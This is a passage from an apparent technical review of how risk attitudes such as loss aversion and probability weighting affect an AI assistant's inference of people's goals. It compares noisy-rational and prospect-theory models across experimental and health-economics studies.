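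An ordinary reward cannot represent some risk attitudes. Lazzati and Metelli describe a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing, and expect most people to be more willing to gamble if they have already collected €1,000. The usual reward in inverse reinforcement learning depends on the current situation and action, so it can reflect past winnings only if the observer includes them in the description of the situation. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each stage of a small game with money, and 10 gave answers that varied with how much they had collected. The group was small and unrepresentative, but the pattern is what one would expect from people whose caution depends on how much they already have.

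The argument does not depend on prospect theory. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) models people who judge an option by its average cost under a pessimistic view of the odds. One version averages only the worst outcomes. If someone judged the original shortcut by the worst 23.5% of what could happen, the fall would have a weight of 21% in that average (5/23.5). That person would be indifferent at c = 37 without loss aversion, and a noisy-rational assistant would still infer 190. Singh and colleagues warn that a robot that assumes people are risk-neutral could badly misjudge them where safety is at stake, such as on the road.

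Attitudes to things other than risk can also be mistaken for what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans simulate an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a model that allows only for random error assigns a very high probability to the task mattering less to Alice than the effort it takes. When Alice finally does the work, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to that conclusion.

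### The same error in health economics

Health services use choices between gambles to decide how much an illness matters. One method, the *standard gamble*, works like the earlier holiday example. The researcher offers a person a choice between living with a health problem for certain and a treatment that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise, then finds the p at which the person is indifferent. Under expected utility, p is the value of living with the problem, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Someone who refuses the treatment because they hate the thought of losing what they have will appear not to mind the illness much.

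In a study of 97 students, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured each student's loss aversion and probability weighting and then corrected for both. In place of p, the corrected value is

w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

For example, if someone is indifferent at p = 0.75, has a loss aversion of λ = 2 and does not distort probabilities, the corrected value is 0.75 / (0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.6. For the mildest of the three health problems in the study, correcting for both loss aversion and probability weighting lowered the average from 0.75 to 0.51. Correcting for loss aversion alone lowered it to 0.63, and correcting for probability weighting alone lowered it to 0.64. The full correction roughly doubles the benefit of curing the problem for a year, from 0.25 to 0.49.

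The result can be checked against a second method, in which the students valued the same problems by saying how many years of life they would give up for full health, a choice that involves no gamble. Before correction, this method gave 0.67 for the mildest problem, significantly less than the gamble did. Lipman and colleagues then corrected it too, for loss aversion and for the curvature of the students' utility for years of life. The corrected value was 0.49, and the difference from the gamble was no longer significant. When they instead fitted standard curves like the ones in the route example, a gap of about 0.1 remained between the two methods.

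The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that risk attitudes had distorted the original figures, though it doesn't prove that the corrected ones are right. The official Dutch value for the same health problem, based on people trading off years of life, is 0.88. The students' uncorrected answers were well below that, and the correction lowered them further.

### When the person really does dread the harm

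A risk-aware assistant can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the person walking to work has a bad hip, and a fall would mean an evening of pain that they would give up 190 minutes to avoid. They judge the odds correctly and give losses and gains equal weight. They also take each route about half the time, so the risk-aware assistant infers c = 37 as before. It mistakes their strong, well-founded dislike of falling for loss aversion and a distorted view of the odds. On the frosty day it sends them over the ice to save 20 minutes, even though the risk of a fall amounts to an expected loss of 57 minutes.

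That mistake wastes 57 − 20 = 37 minutes of the person's time on average. The noisy-rational assistant's mistake, with someone whose c is 37, wastes only 20 − 11 = 9. But which mistake is worse depends on the length of the detour, so neither model is the safer choice in general. At 34 minutes the two mistakes waste about the same amount of time, and with a longer detour, up to 57 minutes, the noisy-rational assistant's mistake is worse.

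The assistant cannot tell which mistake it is making from the person's trips at the original odds, because someone with a bad hip and someone with the standard risk attitudes behave identically at those odds. A later section covers questions the assistant could ask to learn c directly.

Researchers also disagree about whether loss aversion and probability weighting are errors that hide a person's true preference. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, examines a 2001 proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for correcting health surveys. They fit a version of prospect theory to people's choices, keep the estimated utilities, and set loss aversion and probability weighting to neutral values. The risk-aware assistant did much the same when it inferred c = 37 and multiplied it by the unweighted 30%. Sugden argues that fitting the theory to choices cannot show that the discarded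 parts are mistakes, because the analyst decides which parts to call true preference. He finds the method defensible for public decisions about health spending, where officials need a consistent measure of people's welfare. But he argues that private individuals are entitled not to care whether their choices are consistent.

Sugden gives the example of someone who wins a competition and can take €100 or an even chance of €250 or nothing. The gamble looks better if they think of both prizes as gains than if they think of the €100 as already theirs, and Sugden thinks there is no fact about which view is correct. Similarly, the person walking to work might treat the shortcut's arrival time as normal, so that the usual route feels like a loss of 10 minutes. With the other parameters unchanged, an even split between the two routes then implies that c is about 111 instead of 37. Under the noisy-rational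 model, c is 190 either way.

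## Testing which model predicts people's choices

The most direct way to compare the two models is to give people a risky choice with known rewards and odds and see which model better predicts what they choose. Kwon and colleagues did this in their 2020 paper with a survey about a yellow light, an online cup-stacking task and a pair of maze games. The risk-aware model predicted people's choices better in all three, but only the mazes were a hard test for it.

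### The yellow light

Kwon and colleagues recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a late fee. The light turned red 5% of the time in the low-risk version and 95% of the time in the high-risk version, so the expected cost of accelerating was $25 or $475. With a late fee between those amounts, accelerating has the lower expected cost in the low-risk version, and stopping does in the high-risk version.

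The survey also varied what people knew about the chance of a red light and how long they had to answer. Some questions gave no figure, some gave the exact percentage, and others gave a record of earlier cars, such as 19 red lights for 380 cars that had accelerated. Participants answered first with an eight-second limit and then without one.

In a 2021 version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues show that most people stopped under all eight combinations of risk, time limit and information, with shares ranging from 55% to 80%. People did take the payoffs into account. In control questions where one option had a much higher expected reward, they chose it 93% of the time.

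To score the models, Kwon and colleagues fitted each one to the share of people who stopped, then measured how far the predicted share was from the real one. Their measure was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If a share q of people choose an option and the model predicts p, the divergence is

q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

which is zero for a perfect prediction. They report its logarithm, so lower scores are better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. The difference came from the low-risk questions; at 95% the two models did about equally well.

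The earlier ordering result explains this pattern. At 95%, most people took the option with the higher expected reward, and the noisy-rational model can match any such majority with some value of β. At 5%, most people took the other option, which no β can reproduce. The risk-aware model can predict a majority for either option. Kwon and colleagues confirmed this by keeping the odds at 95% and simulating groups of drivers, from mostly cautious to mostly reckless. The risk-aware model fitted the reckless groups too. They take this as a sign that its advantage does not depend on one type of risk. That is fair, but the result also shows that the model rules out little when it is fitted to only one share.

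The learned parameters also differed between the two risk levels. At 5%, the fitted model exaggerated the chance of a red light, while at 95% it was close to risk-neutral. Fitting one set of parameters to both levels would have been a harder test.

### Two towers worth 20 and 21 points

In the online cup-stacking study, 50 people chose which of two towers to build with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but fell 80% of the time, and then earned nothing. Participants learned the odds from videos: all five stable towers stood, but only one of five unstable towers did. The stable tower was the choice of 84%. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the noisy-rational model −1.3. (A later section covers the version in which people stacked cups with a real robot.)

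Predicting 50% for each tower, as in a coin flip, would give a divergence of 0.84 × ln(0.84 / 0.5) + 0.16 × ln(0.16 / 0.5) = 0.254, whose logarithm is −1.4. The noisy-rational model therefore did no better than chance. Its score corresponds to predicting that about 49% of people would choose the stable tower, so the fitted β was almost zero.

The risk-aware model's score of −8.7 means its prediction was within about 0.7 percentage points of the observed 84%. But with 50 participants, the share in a wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%, so the score mostly reflects how closely the model matched this particular group.

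The payoffs make the result more fragile still. The unstable tower has an expected value of 0.2 × 105 = 21 points, only one more than the stable tower. With a power utility x^α, the stable tower is the better choice if

20^α > 0.2 × 105^α, that is, if α < ln 5 / ln 5.25 ≈ 0.97

This curve is almost straight. Even with no curvature, someone who finds seeing a tower collapse worse than losing 1.25 points is right to build the stable one, since 21 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 20. The choice is suboptimal only if participants cared about nothing but points.

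Kwon and colleagues did not include expected utility in the comparison, but it is easy to add. A common way to allow for extra parameters is the *Akaike information criterion*, or AIC:

AIC = 2 × (number of fitted parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

Lower is better, so each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worth having. If 42 of the 50 people chose the stable tower, the models score as follows:

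| Model | Fitted parameters | Best-fitting share for the stable tower | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 50% | −34.7 | 69.3 |
| Noisy-rational, reward in points | 1 | 50% | −34.7 | 71.3 |
| Expected utility, x^α | 2 | 84% | −22.0 | 48.0 |
| Risk-aware | 6 | 84% | −22.0 | 56.0 |

The risk-aware model beats the noisy-rational one even after a penalty for its five extra parameters, so overfitting does not explain the whole result. But expected utility with a square-root utility function and β = 0.68 does better than both, predicting exactly 84%. The risk-aware model's AIC is 50.0 even if we don't count its three parameters for losses, which have no effect here.

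Prospect theory's standard parameters predict the wrong tower. At Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, a 20% chance is weighted as 26%, which gives the unstable tower a value of 0.261 × 105^0.88 = 15.7, compared with 20^0.88 = 14.0 for the stable one. The fitted model must have reached 84% some other way, for example by barely distorting the probabilities. Perhaps people who had watched four out of five towers fall thought the chance of success was even lower than one in five. The study is good evidence that people were cautious, but weak evidence for the probability weighting that distinguishes prospect theory from expected utility.

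The same is true of the yellow light. A person with a concave utility may well stop, accepting a modest late fee to avoid a 5% risk of losing $500. They would also stop if the risk were 95%, since stopping is then safer and cheaper on average.

### What the p-values count

Kwon and colleagues report that the risk-aware model's advantage is highly significant, with p < 0.001 in both studies. The test for the online towers has 29 degrees of freedom, which in a paired test means there were 30 pairs, although 50 people took part. Kwon and colleagues say in a footnote that they used a random-sampling algorithm to draw 30 sets of parameters for each model, so the test apparently compares these sets with each other.

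The driving survey happened to have 30 participants and 30 parameter sets, which makes the problem easy to miss. Its score compares a model's prediction with the whole group's choices, so individual participants have no scores. The 239 degrees of freedom are consistent with eight combinations with 30 parameter sets each.

We can't learn from such a p-value whether the result would hold for other people, because a researcher could make it smaller by drawing more parameter sets, without asking anyone another question. A simple test on people does support the main finding about the towers, since 50 flips of a fair coin would split as unevenly as 42 to 8 only about once in a million tries. The driving results are less secure, because if 55% of 30 people stop, the true share could easily be below half.

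### The mazes

The third study, which Kwon and colleagues describe in an appendix, avoids most of these problems. Seventeen people played two maze games. Each game had two versions with the same walls but different rewards along the paths. Players could see both versions and knew they had a 95% chance of being in the first and a 5% chance of being in the second. They had two minutes to reach one of two goals in as few moves as possible.

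Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each player's moves in one game, then calculated the probability each model assigned to the same player's moves in the other. The risk-aware model's flexibility could hurt it in this *held-out* test, because a model with six parameters can easily fit chance patterns in the first game that make its predictions for the second worse. The risk-aware model still predicted better (p < 0.05), and this time each player had a separate score.

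In two of the test game's choices, most of the 17 players picked the option with the lower average score. Twelve chose a 5% chance of 25 points, worth 1.25 on average, over a certain 2. Fifteen chose a path that gave 0.9 points, with a 5% chance of 1 instead, over a path that gave 1.6 points, with a 5% chance of −8.4 instead. The path they chose averaged 0.905 points, and the one they rejected averaged 1.10.

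| Choice in the test game | Expected value | Value at Tversky and Kahneman's parameters | Players who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of 25 | 1.25 | 2.24 | 12 of 17 |
| 2 for certain | 2 | 1.84 | 5 of 17 |
| 0.9, or 1 with a 5% chance | 0.905 | 0.92 | 15 of 17 |
| 1.6, or −8.4 with a 5% chance | 1.10 | −0.43 | 2 of 17 |

The standard parameters predict both majorities without any fitting. Expected utility is harder to reconcile with these choices than with those in the tower study. A utility function that is concave throughout cannot explain the first majority, and one that is convex throughout cannot explain the second. The maze study is therefore the strongest evidence of the three studies for a risk-aware model, though it had only 17 players and one test game. Kwon and colleagues also chose the time limit so that players would have to calculate roughly, and people with more time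 might have chosen differently.

### Predicting with known rewards is easier than inferring them

In all three studies, the models received the rewards and the odds. Kwon and colleagues list this as a limitation because a robot will not always have that information. It matters even more for goal inference, where the observer does not know the reward.

Suppose an observer watches people choose between the two towers without knowing how much they mind a collapse. The noisy-rational model with β = 1 now fits perfectly, because it predicts 84% if a collapse feels as bad as losing 3.3 points. The model fit poorly when the rewards were fixed, but the inferred reward now accounts for the mismatch, as it did for the person's caution about falling in the route example.

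A prediction test with known rewards is still useful, because the observer cannot make a bad behavioural model fit by adjusting the reward. If people's attitudes to risk carry over from the test to the situation of interest, the model that predicts better is also the better starting point for inferring a goal. But to test the inference itself, a researcher would have to tell participants what each outcome is worth, leave those values out of the data given to the models, and see which model recovers them.

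### Designing a fairer comparison

A test can distinguish between two models only if it includes choices where their predictions differ. In the earlier choice between a sure amount and an 80% chance of $130, both models give the same option the higher probability unless the sure amount is between $74 and $104. Questions with sure amounts outside that range mostly measure β.

In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had trouble telling two models of choice apart. Ten people held the handle of a robot that would either help them reach a target or push them sideways. Before each trial, a screen showed the chance of a sideways push, from 10% to 90%, and they could relax or brace against it. Lin and colleagues fitted each person's choices with a model based on prospect theory and with a logistic regression that predicts the chance of bracing only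 from the chance of a push. The two curves looked much the same, since both models allow people to brace more often as a push becomes more likely. Half of the participants braced almost regardless of the odds, which left little for either model to explain.

The prospect-theory parameters also changed considerably when the fitting procedure started from different values. Lin and colleagues conclude that future experiments should use tasks for which the models make different predictions.

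They also observed that people who weighed up the effort tended to brace on fewer than 10% of trials when the chance of a push was 10%, and often on more than 90% when it was 90%. They interpreted this as a distorted view of the odds, but someone who judges the odds correctly and finds bracing tiring would also hardly ever brace at 10% and nearly always brace at 90%. The standard weighting curve, which inflates small chances, would if anything make people brace more often at 10%.

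If the comparison includes expected utility, the test needs a wider range of odds, because a concave utility can also explain why people prefer sure money to an 80% chance of $130. The same people should also choose between, say, $8 and a 5% chance of $100, where a concave utility and the standard risk-aware model predict different choices. Adding bets that mix gains and losses would test for loss aversion.

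It is possible to estimate how many choices are needed. Suppose someone takes the sure $100 over the gamble 79% of the time, as the risk-aware model predicted earlier at β = 0.1. The best the noisy-rational model can do is 50%, so each choice adds on average

0.79 × ln(0.79 / 0.5) + 0.21 × ln(0.21 / 0.5) = 0.18

to the risk-aware model's lead in log-likelihood. It takes about 17 such choices to favour that model by 20 to 1, if its parameters were fixed beforehand. If all five extra parameters come from the same data, AIC charges 5 for them, and it takes about 28 choices just to break even.

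A model's parameter count is only a rough guide to its flexibility. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measured flexibility directly by fitting prospect theory to made-up data. They took 25 lotteries for which people in a Zurich experiment had stated cash equivalents and generated 100 sets of random answers, requiring only that a better lottery never got a lower value than a worse one. Their scale runs from 0%, for a model that predicts no better than expected value, to 100%, for the best possible prediction.

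| Fitted part of prospect theory | Score on real answers | Average score on random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Curved utility and probability weighting (3 parameters) | 95% | 71% |
| Probability weighting only (2 parameters) | 91% | 51% |
| Curved utility only (1 parameter) | 18% | 19% |

The model's 95% score is less impressive because the same model scores 71% on random answers. The version with probability weighting alone scores only four points lower on the real answers and fits random ones much less well, so Fudenberg and colleagues argue that the weighting parameters are more useful than the curvature of utility. On these lotteries, a curved utility alone did no better with real answers than with random ones, whereas in the tower task it was enough to explain the data.

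### The rule for random error

Both models use a softmax, but how noise enters them can determine which one predicts choices better. Drichoutis and Lusk (2014) give an example in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*. They asked 100 Greek students to make 20 choices between pairs of lotteries, with real money at stake. In one pair, the first lottery paid €2 or €1.60 and the second paid €3.85 or €0.10, with the same odds. They dropped 16 students who had failed a check by choosing the smaller of two certain amounts. Dropping them also removed some of the random error that the models are supposed to describe.

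Drichoutis and Lusk compared expected utility with a version that adds probability weighting, which for gains amounts to the risk-aware model. To score each model, they left out one student at a time, fitted it to everyone else and calculated the log-likelihood of that student's choices. The table gives the totals, where a higher (less negative) number is better.

| How noise enters | Held-out score, expected utility | Held-out score with probability weighting | Estimated γ | Curvature of utility with probability weighting |
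|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of utility | −747.6 | −747.7 | 0.90 | 0.64 (risk-averse) |
| Softmax of utility, scaled by the range of utilities in each pair | −729.0 | −715.8 | 3.3 | −0.02 (neutral) |
| Softmax of the logarithm of utility | −759.8 | −707.1 | 0.37 | −0.50 (risk-seeking) |

With the ordinary softmax, probability weighting raises the log-likelihood on the full data by only 0.8, less than the 1 needed to justify an extra parameter under AIC. It improves the fit a great deal with the other two choice rules, so whether probability weighting seems worth including depends on which rule a researcher tests.

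The inferred attitudes change just as much. A γ of 3.3 means people practically ignore chances below 20%, while a γ of 0.37 means they greatly exaggerate small chances. Under expected utility, by contrast, the estimated curvature stays between 0.58 and 0.68 whichever rule is used. The best held-out score overall, −705.6, came from a mixture model in which about a third of choices followed expected utility and the rest involved probability weighting. A model that predicts choices well may therefore still fail to separate what people value from how they weight probabilities, which is a problem for inferring their goals.

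### New choices, new people, new groups

Which choices to hold out for testing depends on how the system will use the model. An assistant that serves one person for years needs to predict that person's later choices. In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, prospect-theory parameters from one session predicted 68% of the same people's choices in a second session, significantly more than other participants' parameters did. This suggests that risk attitudes are stable enough to be worth learning for each user. But the benchmark for the 68% was chance (50%), so the result does not show that prospect theory predicts choices better than a noisy-rational model fitted to the same person.

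A system that will be used with new groups of people needs to be tested on groups outside its training data, because the model that predicts best for familiar groups may be the riskier choice for new ones. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compares expected utility and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods. When the training and test data came from the same group, machine learning predicted slightly better for most groups, but it was less dependable in new groups. There, the normalised error of prospect theory mostly lay between 1.02 and 2.62, while that of a random forest, one of the machine-learning methods, ranged from 1.02 to 6.42.

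Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, looks at the case where a system has no data of its own and must take its parameters from earlier research. The data are again the 25 Zurich lotteries, with answers from 179 people. A score of 0 means predicting no better than the midpoint between the two prizes, and 1 is the best possible prediction. With parameters fitted to some participants and tested on others, expected value scored 0.49, expected utility 0.62 and prospect theory 0.97. When Einsiedler drew the parameters from the range that earlier studies suggest, prospect theory fell to 0.64 and expected utility to 0.52. With parameters drawn evenly from all the values the theory allows, prospect theory scored −0.50, worse than the midpoint.

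One lottery in the set offered a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs. Its expected value is 19 francs, and Tversky and Kahneman's parameters give a cash equivalent of 15.4. The average answer was 15.2, but individual answers ranged from 1 to 20 francs.

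## Choosing the form and parameters of a risk-aware model

Most of the tests described so far had a few dozen participants. Anyone building prospect theory into a system that infers goals also needs to know whether the theory's patterns hold for people in general, and how much they depend on how people encounter a risk.

### Evidence from large studies

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's original 20 choice problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. As in 1979, the choices were hypothetical. Of the 16 problems that had produced a clear majority in 1979, the pooled majority favored the same option in 15. Most effects were smaller than the originals. The preference for certainty appeared in every country. The weakest result was for the reflection effect,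 in which people are cautious about gains but take risks to avoid losses.

Ruggeri and colleagues count 91% of pairs of choices as consistent with prospect theory and 44% as consistent with expected utility, but flipping a coin would score 75% and 50%. Each pair of two-option choices has four possible outcomes, and prospect theory allows three of them while expected utility allows two. Better evidence for prospect theory is that 47% of the pairs broke expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts, and only 9% broke it in the opposite direction.

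Random choice can also produce some of these patterns, which is why *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) examines how to test expected utility when preferences vary between people and from one occasion to the next. Suppose 60% of a group slightly prefer a safe option and choose it nine times in ten, while the other 40% strongly prefer a gamble. The safe option then gets 54% of the choices. If we divide every probability of winning by four, the differences in expected utility also shrink by a factor of four. Under a softmax over expected utility, the first group now chooses the safer option only 63% of the time. That option's share across the whole group falls to 39%, so the majority choice switches even though everyone is a noisy maximiser of expected utility.

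This objection doesn't apply to the Allais pair described earlier. The two options differ in expected utility by the same amount in both questions, so the softmax predicts that the same share of people will choose the safer option each time. In Kahneman and Tversky's original data, that share fell from 82% in the first question to 17% in the second.

Prospect theory wins by a narrower margin in the largest comparison of theories. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between pairs of gambles for 9,831 problems and paid participants according to one of their choices. They used neural networks, rather than fixed formulas, to learn the best curves for utility and probability weighting, then tested each theory on about 1,000 problems not used for fitting.

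| Model | Problems where it predicts the majority choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory (1979 form) | 82.3% |
| Mixture of two utility curves and two weighting curves | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network that sees both gambles at once | 84.8% |

None of 21 other published theories beat prospect theory, but its lead over expected utility was less than one percentage point. The learned weighting curve overweighted small probabilities much less than usual, which Peterson and colleagues partly attribute to their wider range of problems.

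The larger improvement came from letting the value of a gamble depend on the alternative. The risk-aware model cannot do this because it computes V(a) separately for each option. The mixture has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss-averse. It also has two weighting curves, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that inflates small ones. Which curves apply depends mainly on the outcomes on offer. If people choose this way, parameters learned from one kind of decision may not suit another.

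*A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) gets almost the same accuracy on these data without any curves, by switching among twelve simple rules, such as avoiding the worst outcome or comparing the most likely ones. Its squared error is 0.0117, compared with 0.0114 for the mixture and 0.0222 for expected utility, and it transfers to a second dataset much better than the mixture does. About half the weight goes to rules that pick the left or right option without comparing the two, which Seror reads as inattention among online participants. Rules like these would make goal inference harder, because someone who only avoids the worst outcome reveals which of two outcomes they consider worse, but not by how much.

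It is not clear that people use a few rules. In *How Many Mechanisms* (Seror, 2026), 686 people made at least 400 choices each. For 61.5% of them, a small set of rules fitted the choices better than a fitted version of cumulative prospect theory could explain. But the average difference was only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of people fell to 23% in a stricter test that also resampled the problems.

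### Odds that people learn from experience

Participants in these studies mostly read the odds, whereas a driver or commuter usually has to learn them from experience. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined the results of many experiments and describe a systematic gap between the two situations. People seem to overweight rare events when they read about them, as in the standard curve, but underweight them when they learn from experience. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023) note that researchers have not settled what causes the difference.

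Small samples are part of the explanation. The icy shortcut from the earlier example has a 5% chance of a fall that is as bad as losing 37 minutes. After ten trips, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that the person has never fallen. If they then act as though falls do not happen, the shortcut has a felt value of 7.59, and at β = 0.5 they take it 98% of the time.

A risk-aware assistant that assumes they know the 5% risk and exaggerate it cannot reach that figure. Even at c = 0 it predicts 95%, so it infers that they do not mind falling at all. The noisy-rational assistant infers c = 38, which is almost exactly right, but only because its errors happen to cancel.

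An assistant could instead reverse the weighting curve. With δ = 1.3, a 5% chance counts as about 2%. But the reversed curve would also underweight the risk for someone who fell on one of their ten trips and now thinks the path is more dangerous than it is. Experiments in which people's samples match the true odds have still found that people overweight rare events, both described and experienced, so it seems better to model what the person has seen separately from the weighting curve. For example, if someone's starting belief is worth one fall in 20 trips, ten trips without a fall lower their estimate to 1 in 30. The assistant can put that estimate through the curve in place of the true 5%.

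In many tasks, people can draw on both stated odds and their own experience. Participants in the robot experiment by Lin and colleagues saw the odds on a screen, but some said afterwards that they had relied on earlier trials.

### Prospect theory without any risk

Even when people are told the exact odds, their apparent attitude to risk may have little to do with risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. One set had $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which was $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at any other amount was an error.

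In total, 673 people took part in several versions of the experiment. They overvalued mirrors of unlikely gains and undervalued mirrors of likely ones, about as strongly as they did with lotteries. They also showed loss aversion where no loss was possible. Those who deviated most on mirrors also tended to deviate most on lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a preference for or against risk is a mistake people make when an option is hard to evaluate.

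Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, think the instructions confused people. Three-quarters of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while valuations of lotteries still showed the usual pattern. On the research blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance.

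Simonsohn also explains how careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose 20% of people pick a random value between $0 and $25 and everyone else gives the expected value. The average for a 10% chance of $25 is then 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50, and for a 90% chance it is $20.50. The group appears to overweight the small chance and underweight the large one, although no individual does either. When people instead choose between $2.50 and the gamble, random answers pull the shares towards 50:50 but cannot create a majority for the gamble. This is a reason to estimate risk parameters from choices where possible, and to be a little wary of prospect theory's high scores on the Zurich lotteries, where people stated cash equivalents.

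In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to train participants, whose error rate fell as they went along. Even among participants who made no mistakes, the average valuation of mirrors deviated in the direction of prospect theory, and the link between a person's errors on mirrors and on lotteries remained about as strong.

The two sides are partly describing different people. Most careful participants valued mirrors correctly, but a minority made errors large enough to move the average. The typical careful participant still treated lotteries as prospect theory predicts, so complexity probably explains only part of the pattern.

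Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts the basic finding but draws the opposite conclusion, that seeing the same pattern without risk supports Kahneman and Tversky, because they based their theory on general principles of perception and never claimed that the resulting choices were rational. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada*, denies having rejected prospect theory as a description of behaviour.

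The dispute matters little for prediction as long as the options are presented the same way as before. But if complexity is responsible, an assistant that presents the options more clearly may change the parameters it has learned. A later section covers whether the assistant should correct such mistakes when it acts.

### Risk aversion that comes from noise

The economists Khaw, Li and Woodford go further and derive caution from noise alone. In their account, people perceive amounts of money imprecisely, much as they judge brightness or weight. Because each impression is unreliable, the best guess lies between the impression and the amounts the person usually sees. This makes differences between amounts seem smaller. A prize r times as large as another seems, on average, r^k times as large, where k is 1 for perfect perception and falls towards 0 as perception gets worse.

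In the choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130, the prize is 1.3 times the sure amount. The gamble seems better only if the prize seems more than 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as large. With k = 0.75, it seems only 1.3^0.75 = 1.22 times as large, so the person usually takes the $100, even though they are trying to maximise expected dollars and know the odds exactly. The same happens for any k below about 0.85.

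Noise that enters before a person values the options makes the distinction between noisy-rational and risk-aware models less clear. The softmax adds noise after the valuation, so the better option is always the most likely choice. Earlier noise can make the worse option the most likely choice, even without loss aversion or distorted odds. It also makes people with blurrier perception both more erratic and more cautious, whereas a standard risk-aware model treats these as separate traits.

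An observer could try to tell the accounts apart by making the amounts easier to compare. This should reduce caution that comes from imprecise perception, but not caution that comes from a settled dislike of risk. In the simple version with k = 0.75, however, a 5% chance of $100 is worth only about $2, while people tend to pay more than its expected value of $5. To explain that, the model must also treat the perception of probabilities as imprecise.

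### Choosing the reference point

Anyone who still prefers prospect theory has to decide where gains end and losses begin. So far the sure $100 has counted as a gain from zero. Suppose instead that the person has been counting on $130. The $100 is now a loss of $30, and the gamble offers an 80% chance of no loss and a 20% chance of losing the full $130. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, a 20% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.257, so

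V($100 for sure) = −2.25 × 30^0.88 = −44.9

V(gamble) = −2.25 × 0.257 × 130^0.88 = −41.9

The gamble is now the better of two bad options.

| Reference point | Value of the sure $100 | Value of the gamble | Probability of taking the $100, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 57.5 | 44.0 | 79% |
| $100 | 0 | −21.2 | 89% |
| $130 | −44.9 | −41.9 | 43% |

The middle row describes someone who already thinks of the $100 as theirs. They are even more cautious than the person who starts from zero, because they might lose $100 by gambling. The prediction switches only when the reference point reaches about $125.

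The money and the odds are the same in every row, so an observer cannot infer the reference point from the options alone. It might be what the person has now, what they expected or what a friend received. The observer can treat it as unknown and update on the person's choice. If the three rows are equally likely beforehand and the person takes the gamble, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they were counting on $130 from 33% to 65%.

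Some evidence suggests that this flexibility is worth having. In Seror's analysis of 139 people who made 70 choices each, 14% showed more rule-like behaviour than ordinary cumulative prospect theory could explain. That share fell to 1.4% when the model used the best of six possible reference points for each person. But choosing a reference point from the data makes almost any model fit better, so the choice needs checking on new decisions. Where a task has an obvious reference point, such as the usual route to work, it is simpler to fix the reference point there and test whether the conclusions hold when it is changed.

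### Choosing the weighting curve

The size of the probability distortion matters more than its exact formula when the odds are moderate. Raising γ from 0.61 to 0.9 lowers the chance of taking the sure $100 from 79% to 54%, and Drichoutis and Lusk estimated a value close to 0.9 with an ordinary softmax. Peterson and colleagues also found a mild curve, so an observer who copies the 1992 medians will probably expect too much caution in everyday choices.

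The choice of formula matters a great deal for very rare events. The table compares the 1992 curve with the alternative that Tung and colleagues use, both with γ = 0.61.

| Stated chance | Weight, 1992 curve | Weight, exp(−(−ln p)^γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 13% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.70% |

At a probability of one in a million, the second curve gives more than thirty times as much weight as the first. Tversky and Kahneman's gambles went no lower than 1%, so the bottom two rows are extrapolations based on the formula's shape. A system that infers how much people dread a car crash would depend almost entirely on that extrapolation.

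A modeler also has to choose between the original and cumulative versions of prospect theory. The two are identical for an option that offers a single gain or nothing. For other options, the value under the 1979 version can jump when one prize is replaced by several slightly different ones, as with the earlier ticket that paid between $80 and $99. Mononen (2025), in *An Axiomatization of Prospect Theory*, shows that such jumps are part of the theory's structure.

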